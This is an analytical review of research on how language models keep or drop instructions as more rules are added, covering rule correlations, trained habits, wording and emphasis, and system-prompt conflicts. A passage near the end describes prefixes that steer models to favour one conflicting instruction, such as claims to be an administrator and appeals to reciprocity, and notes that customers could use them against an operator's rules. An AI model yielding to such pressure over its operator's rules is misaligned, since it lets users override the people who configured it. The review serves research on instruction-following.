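The coefficient φ is 1 if the two rules always fail together, 0 if one rule is equally likely to fail whether or not the other does, and −1 if exactly one of them fails in every reply. If each rule fails in 40 of 100 replies, both fail in 16 replies when φ is 0, about 18 when it is 0.067, and 28 when it is 0.5.

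Vasileva calculated φ for 601 pairs of rules, adjusting for the length of the list. She did this separately for each model so that weak models wouldn't make every pair look related. The mean was 0.067, and just over half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest values were for rules that depend on the same feature of the reply. For example, φ was 0.501 for the exact sentence count and the acrostic, which needs one sentence per letter. If a model writes six sentences when both rules require five, it breaks both, though neither rule has made the other harder to follow.

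If obeying one rule meant breaking another, the correlation between obeying the two (φ) should be negative, but Vasileva found only one pair of rules with a φ below −0.05. She concludes that interference between pairs doesn't cause the collapse and that choosing rules more carefully won't prevent it.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger negative correlations among 21 business-style rules. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation between replying in JSON and opening with a set marker was −0.531. This figure can't describe a trade-off between passes and failures in individual replies, because Qwen3 obeyed each rule at least 99.6% of the time. Purpura and colleagues calculated their correlations from the rates at which pairs of rules passed together, so the figures aren't comparable with Vasileva's φ. Their finding that required keywords make it harder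 to keep text readable is plausible, but it doesn't refute hers.

The larger problem is that φ can be zero even when adding one rule makes a model break another much more often. Suppose Larkway's model keeps to the word limit in 95% of replies when that is the only rule, but in 60% when the prompt also contains the medical rule. If that 60% is the same whether or not the reply gives the assistance number, the two rules fail independently and φ is 0, even though adding the medical rule lowers compliance with the word limit by 35 percentage points. In the extreme case, a model always writes JSON and always drops the heading, so neither result varies and φ is undefined.

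Vasileva's own results show that models follow each rule less often when they are given more rules. The average per-rule pass rate fell from 70.7% with one rule to 29.2% with twelve, and she fits this decline with a formula in which each added rule multiplies the rate by 0.922. If rules had no effect on one another, the rate would have stayed near 71%. Her low φ values show that the decline isn't concentrated in rules that fail together, but not whether it comes from specific combinations of rules or from the length of the list.

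### From per-rule to joint pass rates

If rules failed independently, and each passed with probability p, a reply would pass all k rules with probability pᵏ. With eight rules, Vasileva's models passed 41% of individual checks, so 0.41⁸, or 0.08%, of replies would pass all eight. The observed rate was 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

Averaging over unequal models can produce a gap of this size. If half the models pass 75% of checks and half pass 7%, the average is 41%. The better half obey all eight rules in 10% of replies (0.75⁸) and the others almost never do, so the overall joint rate is 5%, even though every failure is independent. Vasileva's 15 models ranged from 12% to 80%, but most were near the middle, so mixing them has a smaller effect:

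| Calculation for eight rules | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| All models pass 41% of checks | 0.08% |
| Half pass 75%, half pass 7% | 5.0% |
| Each of the 15 models at its own rate | 1.5% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Differences between models explain only part of the gap, because the same excess appears within single models. GPT-5.5 passed 85.8% of checks in six-rule lists, which implies a joint rate of 40% if rules fail independently, but it obeyed all six rules at least half the time. Claude 4.7 Opus passed 80.2% of checks in five-rule lists, which implies 33%, but it also obeyed all five rules at least half the time.

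Some of the excess comes from replies that fail as a whole. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer in the required tags only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the programs checked its reasoning along with its answer. Across all list lengths it passed 42.1% of individual checks and 39.4% of complete lists, so it usually passed everything or almost nothing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same problem. Vasileva attributes both results to the scoring rather than to skill at combining rules.

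Lists also differ in difficulty. If half are easy and half are hard, perfect replies will cluster in the easy ones and lift the average, just as strong models do. Vasileva's retry experiment supports this. Three models answered each prompt five times, and the chance of at least one perfect reply rose only about two fifths as much as it would have if the attempts were independent, because a model tended to repeat its failures on the same prompt.

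Even weak correlations add up over a whole list. If every pair among eight rules had a φ of 0.067 because some replies are more careful than others, the joint rate would be about 0.5% under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial). That is six times the rate if the rules were fully independent.

Most pairs of rules in Vasileva's data can thus fairly be described as nearly independent, but assuming independence is a poor way to predict how many replies will follow every rule. Multiplying the per-rule rates gives an estimate that is too low when failures cluster. The estimate is too high when the prompt contains two rules that can't both be followed, because then no reply can follow every rule.

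### What screening removes

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different kinds of list. Vasileva removed contradictory combinations before testing, whereas Anand and Chattaraj left them in and counted the resulting failures. The two collections of rules are about equally contradictory. Vasileva's screening removed 32% of random four-rule combinations, 82% of those with eight rules and about 98% of those with twelve. Based on Anand and Chattaraj's count of impossible pairs, about 70% of random eight-rule lists from their collection contain at least one such pair, as do 93% of twelve-rule lists.

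Her claim that no choice of rules can prevent the collapse therefore applies only to lists without contradictions. Removing one of two contradictory rules can raise the joint rate from zero, a larger gain than she got from any remedy she tried.

Real system prompts probably fall between the two designs. Operators don't pick rules at random, and few would ask for both 50 words and 150. But they add rules at different times and for different reasons, and some contradictions appear only in certain conversations. In Larkway's prompt, for example, rule 2 requires answers in the customer's language, and rule 8 requires a closing sentence in English. The two rules are compatible in an English chat, so a tester who uses only English messages won't find the conflict. When a customer writes in Spanish, the model must either end in English or translate the sentence, and a strict checker will record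 a failure either way.

### When one rule breaks another

One rule interferes with another if the model follows the second rule alone and alongside unrelated rules, but breaks it when the first is added. The comparison with unrelated rules matters because adding any rule increases the load. Anand and Chattaraj's pairs come close to this test, since each rule appears with 21 different partners, some of which reduce compliance with it far more than others. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports a simpler before-and-after comparison, in which adding one contradictory rule to a consistent instruction significantly lowered compliance with the original rule. Some loss is unavoidable, though, when two rules directly contradict each other.

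If rules interfere in this way, those most likely to conflict with others should fail first. These include rules that set the form of the whole reply, dictate its first or last line, or require an exact count that following other rules can change. A ban on one word rarely conflicts with other rules because it leaves nearly all of the reply free. When rules do conflict, which one the model drops seems to depend partly on its usual behavior.

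This fits the ranking in both studies, where models follow rules on wording for longer than rules on structure. Interference is a less certain cause of the ranking in Vasileva's lists, because she had removed the impossible combinations and compliance with structural rules still declined twice as fast. The remaining rules may still interfere more mildly. For example, a model can write exactly six sentences and make each at least eight words long, but each rule leaves fewer ways to follow the other. Her data could settle this if someone compared the pass rate for sentence counts in lists with other sentence rules to the rate in equally long lists without them.

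Larkway could run a similar check on its closing sentence. If the language rule interferes with the sentence, the model will drop or translate it in Spanish chats and keep it in English chats of the same length. If the problem is that the model's attention is spread too thin, the sentence should disappear from both at about the same rate.

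## Are rules that oppose trained habits dropped first?

A rule can also compete with something outside the prompt. Larkway's ban on bullet points (rule 4), for example, competes with a model's habit of writing lists. If added load weakens the rule but not the habit, models should drop against-default rules like this one first.

### How a habit acts on a reply

Models acquire many of their habits in post-training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) traces these habits to the example answers that people write for models to learn from. The examples share a style, with correct facts, clean spelling, commented code, and bullet points for advice from several angles. A model trained on them gives a bullet point a high probability wherever the examples would have one. The model writes one token at a time, so a ban on bullet points has to lower that probability at every place where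 a list could begin.

In an invented example, a Larkway reply has five places where a list could begin. Without Rule 4, one model begins a list at any given place with a probability of 88% (2 logits), and another does so with a probability of 1.8% (−4 logits). Rule 4 lowers both figures by 7 logits when it is the only rule, but by only 5 when it is one of many.

| Model | No rule | Rule alone | Rule among many |
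|---|---|---|---|
| Fond of lists | 0 | 97 | 78 |
| Rarely writes lists | 91 | 100 | 99.9 |

*Replies without a list, in per cent.*

Load weakens the rule against lists equally for both models, but only the model that tends to write lists breaks it noticeably more often as a result. The difference between the models may be smaller than this suggests, because a model that has already written two sentences of prose is less likely to begin a list in the third. In that case, the habit would cause most violations at the start of the reply.

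The second model uses no lists in 91% of its replies even when no rule bans them, so most of its replies that follow the rule would have done so anyway.

### Requests that reverse the house style

Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, that ask models to go against their trained habits. The table describes the eight types of question by what a model has to do. Judge models scored the answers and, after some tuning, agreed with human judges 98% of the time. The last two columns compare two versions of the same Qwen3 model, one of which is a reasoning model that works through the problem in writing before it answers.

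| What the model has to do | o3 | Qwen3 235B, reasoning | Qwen3 235B, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code without comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Obey only the last of several changed requests | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Answer from a text that contains false statements | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Make a set number of deliberate mistakes in a text | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Answer a set number of easy questions wrongly | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
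| Give advice without lists or paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Notice that a familiar puzzle asks something simpler | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Point out that none of the offered answers is right | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| All questions | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

*Scores on the English questions, in per cent.*

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score. The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models would probably do better, but the differences between types are still informative.

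The reasoning version of Qwen3 beat the non-reasoning version by 14 points overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model reflect on its habits before it answers. That explanation fits the results for giving advice without lists, where the reasoning version led by 36 points. But the reasoning version did slightly worse at leaving comments out of code, and 29 points worse at identifying when none of the offered answers was right.

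Correct reasoning didn't prevent one of the published errors. Claude 4 Opus worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams and saw that 75 wasn't among the options, but still chose 45 as a reasonable middle value. The question included no instruction to reject a faulty set of options, so the model made a poor judgement rather than breaking a rule. Questions like this have little bearing on an operator's list of rules.

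Several other types oppose a trained habit but are also difficult in themselves. One question asks for exactly three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. Claude 4 Opus failed it, according to the published analysis, because its last sentence contained four typos. The extra typo is a counting error, like missing an exact word count, rather than the result of a habit of correct spelling. Answering exactly five of ten easy questions wrongly also requires the model to count.

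Rules against commenting code and against using lists in advice are better tests of habit, because neither requires much counting or calculation. Yet the non-reasoning Qwen3 scored 85% on the comment rule and 22% on the list rule. Whether a rule opposes a convention therefore predicts little about whether a model will obey it. The habit of writing lists may be stronger than the habit of commenting code, or lists may be harder to avoid in the advice questions. One of these questions asks for at least 23 high-protein foods with the benefits of each, "strictly" without bullet points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replied with a numbered list. The researchers count this as a failure, but the model may have taken "bullet point format" literally.

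Zhang and colleagues also let five models try each question 32 times and kept the best answer. Four then reached or came close to 90%, which they take as a sign that the models are able to follow the requests. This is weak evidence, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 32. A better check on difficulty would be to reverse each request, for example by asking for code with comments, and compare the scores. *Inverse IFEval* doesn't include these reversed requests, so it can't show how much of a low score comes from habit.

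### Finding the default by withholding a rule

Huang and colleagues tested what models do by default for many of their rules, rather than assuming it. Nine models did coding tasks without the rule in the prompt. If at least five did what the rule would have forbidden, such as writing an extra documentation file, the researchers classed the rule as against-default. In the main test, each model did every task three times, under rules from sources including the system prompt, project files, tool descriptions and the user's messages.

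| Model | All rules | Against-default rules | Other rules (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 81 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 | 82 |

*Per-rule pass rates for six of the 12 models, in per cent.*

All 12 models did worse on against-default rules. Their pass rates on these rules were 3.6 to 7.4 points below their overall scores, with an average shortfall of 5.81 points. But the overall score includes the against-default rules, so this comparison understates how far they lag behind the rest. Let f be the share of checks that concern against-default rules, A the pass rate on those checks and R the pass rate on the remaining ones. Then

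overall = f · A + (1 − f) · R

and rearranging gives

R − A = (overall − A) / (1 − f)

Of the 37,616 checks, 19,449 concerned against-default rules, so f is 0.517. Dividing 5.81 by 1 − f, or 0.483, gives a gap of 12.0 points. Models obeyed about 72% of the against-default rules and 84% of the others. The last column of the table applies the same formula to each model, assuming f is about the same for all of them.

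The gap between rules that oppose the default and rules that match it may be even wider, because the "other" rules include many that Huang and colleagues class as neutral, meaning they do neither.

The labels are less reliable than the design suggests, because only 44% of the against-default checks used a label from the withholding test. Another 47% used labels the researchers had already assigned, and the origin of the remaining 9% is unknown. When Huang and colleagues used only the rules with a clear result from the withholding test, the average shortfall against the overall score rose from 5.8 to 11.8 points. A different mix of rules could explain part of that rise, but the shortfall should have shrunk if the researchers' assigned labels had created it.

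The evidence is also somewhat circular, because five of the 12 models were in the withholding test and so helped define the defaults. Their average shortfall was 6.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the other seven, so the overlap can't explain much of the shortfall.

The judge model is a bigger worry, since a second judge often disagreed with it. Huang and colleagues didn't keep the second judge's individual verdicts, so they can't tell whether the gap would remain with a different judge. Their 5,013 program-only checks provide some reassurance. On these, all 12 models again scored lower on against-default rules than they did overall, by an average of 13.1 points. The formula turns that into a gap of about 16 points from the other rules. The exact size means little, because only 977 of the checks concerned against-default rules and programs check some kinds of rule more often than others. But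 a biased judge can't have produced the gap on these checks, since no judge was involved.

Part of the 12-point gap comes from where the rules appeared. All the scored rules in user messages happened to be against-default, and models obeyed only 54.5% of these user-message rules. Excluding them would shrink the gap to between 10 and 11 points.

Difficulty could explain some of the rest. A rule that requires an extra test run adds work that can go wrong. The model may not need to do any work to follow a rule that matches its default, and it often passes such a rule by coincidence. The models largely had trouble with the same rules, with an average correlation of 0.80 between each model's pass rates and the group's. This may be because they share habits or because some rules are hard for any model.

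The 12-point gap is still a useful warning for operators, because they usually write rules to change what a model does. A model that follows 84% of the rules that don't oppose its trained habits may follow only 72% of those that do. However, without single-rule pass rates, nobody can tell whether the gap would be just as large if each rule were given alone.

### Choosing between opposite rules

Researchers can reduce the effect of a rule's difficulty by making a model choose between two rules that it usually follows when given one at a time. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models from 2024, which followed the rules 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. The six pairs of conflicting rules included writing in capitals or in lower case, writing at least 300 words or fewer than 50, writing at least ten sentences or fewer than five, and using or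 avoiding the words "awesome" and "need".

To find out which rule a model preferred, they put both in the user's message, gave neither priority and averaged the results over both orders. They define constraint bias as

CB = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ is the share of replies that follow only the first rule and R₂ the share that follow only the second. A value of 0 means no preference, and 1 or −1 means that the same rule always wins. At 0.5, one rule wins three times as often as the other, and many of the measured biases were stronger than that.

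All six models preferred lower case to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and avoiding the keywords to using them. These preferences look like habits, although Geng and colleagues didn't record what the models wrote with neither rule in the prompt. Writing entirely in lower case can't be the default, because normal prose starts sentences with capitals and so breaks both the lower-case rule and the capitals rule. The bias score leaves out replies that break both rules, so it shows only that when the models followed one of the two, they tended to follow the one closer to normal prose.

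The results on length are harder to explain by habit. Qwen2.5 7B was much more likely to follow a rule to write fewer than 50 words than a rule to write at least 300. But like the other models, it was also more likely to follow a rule to write at least ten sentences than a rule to write fewer than five. If it had been defaulting to its usual length, it should have followed the longer option more often in both cases or the shorter option more often in both. Some of these biases may come from how the rules are worded or how easy they are to satisfy.

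When the system prompt contained one rule and the user's message contained its opposite, the models followed the system prompt in only 10% to 46% of replies on average. For some pairs of rules, a model favoured the same option whichever message contained it. A model that leans toward lower case may therefore follow an operator's rule to use lower case but drop a rule to use capitals when a customer asks for the opposite.

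Vasileva also forced models to choose, using 444 prompts that no reply could satisfy. Default behaviour seemed to explain which rule the models kept, but her single-rule pass rates suggest another explanation:

| Rule the models kept | Pass rate alone (%) | Rule the models gave up | Pass rate alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 98 | Avoid one letter | 47 |
| Use no digits | 99 | Include numbers with a given sum | 49 |
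| Alternate short and long sentences | 87 | Make sentences grow longer | 64 |
| Complete a ranking puzzle | 65 | Avoid one letter | 47 |

In all four pairings, models kept the rule they follow more reliably when it is given alone. Difficulty therefore predicts the choices at least as well as habit does, and it also applies to the ranking puzzle, which doesn't occur in ordinary writing. Difficulty and habit are hard to separate because a habit can make a rule difficult, as with the ban on a common letter.

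Vasileva reports that these priorities held across all 15 models and stayed the same as the number of rules grew. If adding rules made models fall back on their habits, the priorities should have become stronger in longer lists. But they could hardly have become stronger, because models almost never obeyed the losing rule even in short lists.

### Opposite rules that models follow equally well

Difficulty is less of a problem in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses 41 pairs of opposite rules about language, formatting, word choice, tone and content, and a program checks each rule. When a prompt contained only one of the rules, each of the eight models obeyed it at least 94% of the time on average.

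That baseline is also evidence that habits seldom defeat a simple, clear rule when no other rule competes with it. A model can't reply in both JSON and plain prose, so at least one of those rules must oppose what it would otherwise do on a given task, and the same is true of many other pairs. Yet models obey such rules 94% of the time. The low scores on *Inverse IFEval* are therefore probably due partly to the difficulty of its questions, as well as to their strangeness.

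The results changed when the system prompt and the user gave opposite instructions. Depending on the model, between 10% and 96% of replies followed the system prompt's rule, with Llama 3.1 8B the lowest. For this model, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which rule a reply would follow, using the pair of rules, the style of the two messages and which rule was in which message. It was right 80% of the time on a balanced set of outcomes, where guessing would score 50%. What the rules required evidently mattered, because the model followed the user's rule more often in some kinds of conflict than in others.

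The researchers then tried to make Llama obey the system prompt by altering its internal state as it generated text. On four of the pairs, this raised compliance from 13% to 53%, but the effect depended heavily on which rule was in the system prompt. In the conflict between JSON and plain text, compliance reached 85% with one rule in the system prompt but barely changed with the other. In the conflict between past and present tense, it reached 95%, again with only one of the two rules.

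Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to a limit of the adjustment they used. A habit could also produce it, because pushing a model toward what it already tends to write should be easier than pushing it away, but they didn't measure what the model writes by default. Their experiment shows that a rule's content affects how likely the model is to follow it over a user's request, but not that the more habitual option wins.

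### With one rule and with three

None of this shows whether compliance with rules that oppose a model's defaults falls faster than compliance with other rules as an operator adds more of them. To show that, an experiment has to vary both whether a rule opposes the defaults and how many rules the model is given.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *ReFormBench*. They first had each model answer 910 questions without any formatting rules. A rule opposes the default if it forbids something in the model's answer, such as a bulleted list, or requires something the answer lacked. The same rule can therefore oppose a model's default on one question and match it on another.

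The main test had 5,000 instructions with three formatting rules each. For one model, Qwen3.6 27B, the researchers also collected separate answers to each rule. This gave them 7,959 checks on rules that opposed the model's default and 7,041 on rules that matched it, at both levels of load.

| Rules | Alone | With two others | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the default | 86.80 | 84.05 | −2.75 |
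| Matching the default | 91.33 | 87.30 | −4.03 |

*Pass rates of Qwen3.6 27B, in per cent. Changes are in percentage points.*

As in Harness-IF, the model did worse on rules that opposed its default than on rules that matched it. But the gap was already 4.5 points when each rule was given alone, and it narrowed to about 3.3 points when three were given together. Adding rules therefore reduced performance more on rules that matched the default, which is the opposite of what the habit explanation predicts.

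The against-default rules lost less than the matching rules whichever measure is used. They kept 96.8% of their single-rule pass rate, while the matching rules kept 95.6%. In logits, the losses were 0.22 and 0.43, respectively. If load had weakened every rule by 0.22 logits, the matching rules would have lost only about 1.9 percentage points, not 4.

The gap could have narrowed by chance. If the checks were independent, the 1.28-point difference between the two losses would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The result is therefore better evidence that the gap didn't widen much than that it shrank.

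This experiment might also miss an effect of habit. A rule counts as matching the default if the model's own answer had the feature in question, even if the rule demands details that the answer lacked. For example, if a model uses headings anyway, a rule that requires three headings with particular names counts as a match, although the model wouldn't produce that number or those names out of habit. This may be why the model broke almost 9% of the matching rules even when it had only one rule to follow.

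Other rules can also change a model's default. Gao and colleagues measured the default in an answer without formatting rules, but a model that leaves tables out of such an answer may be more inclined to add one when another rule calls for a structured comparison. A ban on tables that had matched the default would then oppose it.

Selection is another problem. The researchers discarded the instructions that were easiest for models with all three rules together, so an easy rule was more likely to stay in the test if the other two rules caused difficulty. This could exaggerate the losses of the matching rules, which were easier to begin with.

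Three rules are also not many to follow at once. The model obeyed all three in 64% of replies, compared with the 70% predicted from its answers to each rule alone, so combining the rules reduced compliance somewhat. But a trained habit that makes little difference with three rules might make more with 30.

Gao and colleagues found that ten models varied widely in how consistently they followed rules that opposed their defaults. Kimi K3, the best of them, obeyed about 80% of these rules in every instruction where they appeared, while Qwen3 235B obeyed 55% that consistently. There is no comparable measure for rules that match the default, and a rule that appears more often is harder to obey every time, so these results don't show how much habit contributed.

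Results for individual rules are mixed too. Writing entirely in capitals, leaving out commas and avoiding a common letter all go against ordinary English, but in Mittal's and Vasileva's experiments, models clearly followed only the capitals rule less often under added load. Opposing a habit may make a rule more fragile in some cases, but it isn't enough by itself to make models drop the rule.

Larkway could test this more decisively with two models, one that tends to use lists and one that tends to avoid them. It would give each model a rule to use bullet points and, separately, a rule not to, testing each rule alone and then among 20 others. If habit determines which rule is followed less when others are added, compliance should fall more for the ban in the model that tends to use lists, and more for the requirement in the other model. If one rule is simply harder to follow alongside many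 others, compliance with that rule should fall more in both models.

The tester would also need to run the longer prompt without either bullet rule, because the other 20 rules could change what each model does by default. Gao and colleagues already have part of the data, since ten models with different defaults answered the same 5,000 instructions, but they have single-rule answers from only one of those models.

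## Does the wording of a rule decide whether it survives?

Larkway can't retrain the model it uses, but it can rewrite its rules. If the model drops a rule because of weak wording, it should follow a better-worded version for longer as the prompt fills up.

### Emphasis and precision

Rule 1 tells Larkway's model to use a calm, friendly tone. Larkway could strengthen it in two ways:

- "IMPORTANT: always use a calm, friendly tone."
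- "Use a calm, friendly tone: address the customer by name, use no exclamation marks and never say that the customer made a mistake."

The version in capitals is more salient because it stands out from the rules around it, but it adds no information about what to write. The longer version is more specific. Capitals won't help if the model interprets "friendly" differently from Larkway, and extra detail may not help if the model is no longer taking the rule into account at all.

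In practice the two are hard to separate. The longer version has about three times as many words as the version in capitals, so it would get about three times as much attention if all tokens had equal attention scores. The longer version also changes the requirement slightly, since a reply can meet all three conditions and still sound cold.

Emphasizing one rule may work even when emphasizing every rule doesn't. Suppose the word "IMPORTANT" adds 1 to a rule's attention scores, each rule has 20 tokens, and the scores in a 2,000-token text are otherwise equal.

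| Number of rules | No emphasis | Emphasis on this rule only | Emphasis on every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

*One rule's share of attention, in per cent.*

With eight rules, Larkway could emphasise all of them with little downside, because the extra attention comes from the rest of the text. With 90 rules, there is almost no other text to take it from, so the rules mostly take attention from one another. Nobody has shown that a word like "IMPORTANT" adds a fixed amount of attention. But the problem would remain if the word worked through its meaning, because writers use it to show what to deal with first, and it can't do that when every rule has it.

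### A reminder that also removed half the work

Mittal reports the most striking result for salience. The main experiment added a second task to prompts with one formatting rule. Another version of the prompts put the rule first, under the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. Pass rates rose to between 90% and 100% for all three models, often above their rates with no added task.

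| Added task | Pass rate, ordinary prompt (%) | Pass rate, reminder version (%) | Reply length, ordinary prompt (tokens) | Reply length, reminder version (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trivia question | 84.3 | 92.6 | 558 | 248 |
| One maths problem | 81.3 | 92.1 | 624 | 317 |
| Five maths problems | 69.8 | 96.9 | 1,150 | 993 |
| Summary of a news article | 81.1 | 99.5 | 629 | 324 |

*Averages over the three models.*

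Mittal credits the recovery to salience. But the reminder version also left out the original prompt's writing task and kept only its formatting rule. One original prompt asked for an article about conflict in sports teams, entirely in capitals, and then for the answer to a trivia question. The reminder version asked only for a trivia answer in capitals. A model is less likely to slip into lower case in two sentences than in a whole article.

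Shorter replies can't explain all of the recovery, because the version with five maths problems had replies of nearly the same length and recovered the most. But that version had one job instead of two, which gave little opportunity for the most common failure Mittal reports, applying a rule to only one part of the reply. The reminder version also stated the scope of some rules more clearly, for example by saying that the "entire response" must be in capitals. Mittal acknowledges that the experiment didn't test the label, the closing reminder and the extraction of the rule separately.

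A further experiment did isolate the closing reminder. Mittal gave the models one, two, three or five rules with zero, one or three maths problems, and ran each combination with and without the reminder. With the reminder, the average joint pass rate rose from 77.0% to 82.8% for o4-mini, from 91.7% to 94.2% for Llama and from 77.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek. These gains are far smaller than the 13 to 18 points in the main experiment.

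The reminder seemed to do harm in some combinations. DeepSeek's joint pass rate with five rules and one maths problem fell from 70% to 40%. Mittal concludes that one general reminder can't keep several rules prominent, which agrees with the arithmetic for emphasis on every rule. But each combination had only ten prompts, so DeepSeek's drop amounts to three replies. Even o4-mini's average gain of 5.8 points has a margin of error of about 10 points if the replies were independent. The experiment also left out the closing phrase and JSON, which were among the rules most often broken when a task was added and so had the most room to improve. It therefore gives little support to the large benefit in the main experiment, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

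### Emphasis when two instructions conflict

In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues put one rule in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message. They also compared wordings. The simple version of a rule was a single sentence, such as a requirement for at least ten sentences. The detailed version added advice about exploring perspectives and giving examples, and the researchers expanded the task in the same way. For emphasis, they put "You must always follow this constraint" before the system prompt's rule.

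| Model | Simple | Simple, emphasised | Detailed | Detailed, emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2 | 31.7 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 32.6 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 63.8 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

*Replies that followed only the system prompt's rule, in per cent.*

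Emphasis raised the average from 23.5% to 33.4% for simple rules and from 26.0% to 30.7% for detailed ones. Detail had no consistent effect on conflicts, since it doubled Claude's score but cut GPT-4o's by a quarter. When a prompt had only one rule, all six models followed the detailed version less often, by about 4 points on average. This is weak evidence about specificity, though, because the added text made the rules longer without making them more exact. For example, "at least ten sentences" is already exact, and adding "well-developed" makes it vaguer.

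Explicitly naming the rule that takes priority helped much more. With both rules in the user's message, telling the model to follow the first constraint provided produced an average of 35.0%. Labelling the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", and telling the model to follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2, raised that to 69.9%. The labels may have made the rules easier to notice, but they also removed any doubt about which was "the first constraint". An operator who expects customers to ask for bullet points may therefore gain more by saying which instruction takes priority than by writing "always" in front of rule 4.

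Emphasised wording also worked much less well than changes inside the model. On the same conflicts, Zeng and colleagues raised compliance with the system prompt to between 70% and 92% in three models by adjusting value vectors, compared with 9% to 32% for the emphasised wording. Their adjustment strengthened the operator's rule and weakened the user's. Rewording rule 4 can't weaken the user's rule in this way, because the operator writes rule 4 before the customer sends a message.

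A phrase can change which instruction a model follows even if it doesn't describe the task. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 short prefixes in 13 categories, including claims of authority, appeals to urgency and reminders of past favours. They gave five models 50 pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity and to argue that it lowers it, and placed a prefix before the second instruction. Without a prefix, models tried to satisfy both instructions in 75% to 97% of replies.

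As a control, the researchers inserted nonsense text of similar length. Even this changed some choices, and the two Qwen models followed only the second instruction in 42.1% of cases. Meaningful prefixes raised that share to 64% for one and 60% for the other. Across the five models, meaningful prefixes increased this share by 43% to 233% relative to the nonsense control.

The five models largely agreed on which prefixes worked. Appeals to reciprocity ("I've been patient and understanding with you"), claims to be an administrator, and direct commands to focus on one thing had the strongest effects. Hypothetical framing and claims that other AI systems had complied had the weakest. The ten best prefixes led models to follow only the second instruction in 74% to 85% of replies, and the ten worst did so in less than 11%.

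Geng and colleagues never put prefixes before both instructions, so these results cover only a marked instruction against an unmarked one, where emphasis has the best chance of working. Some prefixes also do more than add prominence. "Make this the sole focus right now" is practically an order to drop the other instruction. Both instructions were in the user's message, so the experiment didn't test prefixes in a system prompt. It does suggest that a customer can use the same phrases to weaken a rule, however well Larkway has worded it.

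### A clear rule that a coding agent kept dropping

Coding agents read standing rules from a configuration file, which is a text file stored with the code. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested one such rule in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The rule told the agent that every new or changed function (a self-contained block of code) "MUST begin" with the comment "// @tracked", and explained that an audit system needed it. Without the rule, the agent never wrote the comment in 1,669 functions, so it was not adding the comment by accident when the rule was present.

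This wording was emphatic, exact and supported by a reason. In the main tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent still followed it in only 60% to 68% of functions. McMillan didn't vary the wording, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker version would have done worse. It varied four features of the files around the rule:

| Feature | Versions compared | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
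| Position of rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One file; two; two plus files for individual folders | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contrary rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by roughly 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for the contrary rule.

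The evidence on position is weaker. Compliance was 5.9 points lower at the bottom of the file than at the top, with a margin of error of about the same size, so the true difference could be close to 12 points, although McMillan claims that the study rules out differences above about 6. The result on length is also hard to apply to attention, because an agent reads a lot of code during a session, and 475 extra lines of configuration may not much change the rule's share of the text it reads.

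The contrary rule told the agent to keep function bodies clean and not to put comments inside them. It made no difference, although models in *Control Illusion* often dropped a rule when also given its opposite. Perhaps the agent treated the demand for a specific comment as an exception to the general ban. That would mean specificity helped, but McMillan would have needed an equally specific ban on "// @tracked" to test this.

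Compliance changed more within sessions than between file designs. With each additional function, the odds that the agent included the comment fell by an average of 5.6%. At that rate, a compliance rate of 70% would drop to about 57% ten functions later. The decline varied widely between tasks. It was steep when the agent built an analytics dashboard, gentler when it reworked a sidebar, and absent overall when it added a login system. For one kind of file in the dashboard task, compliance fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth.

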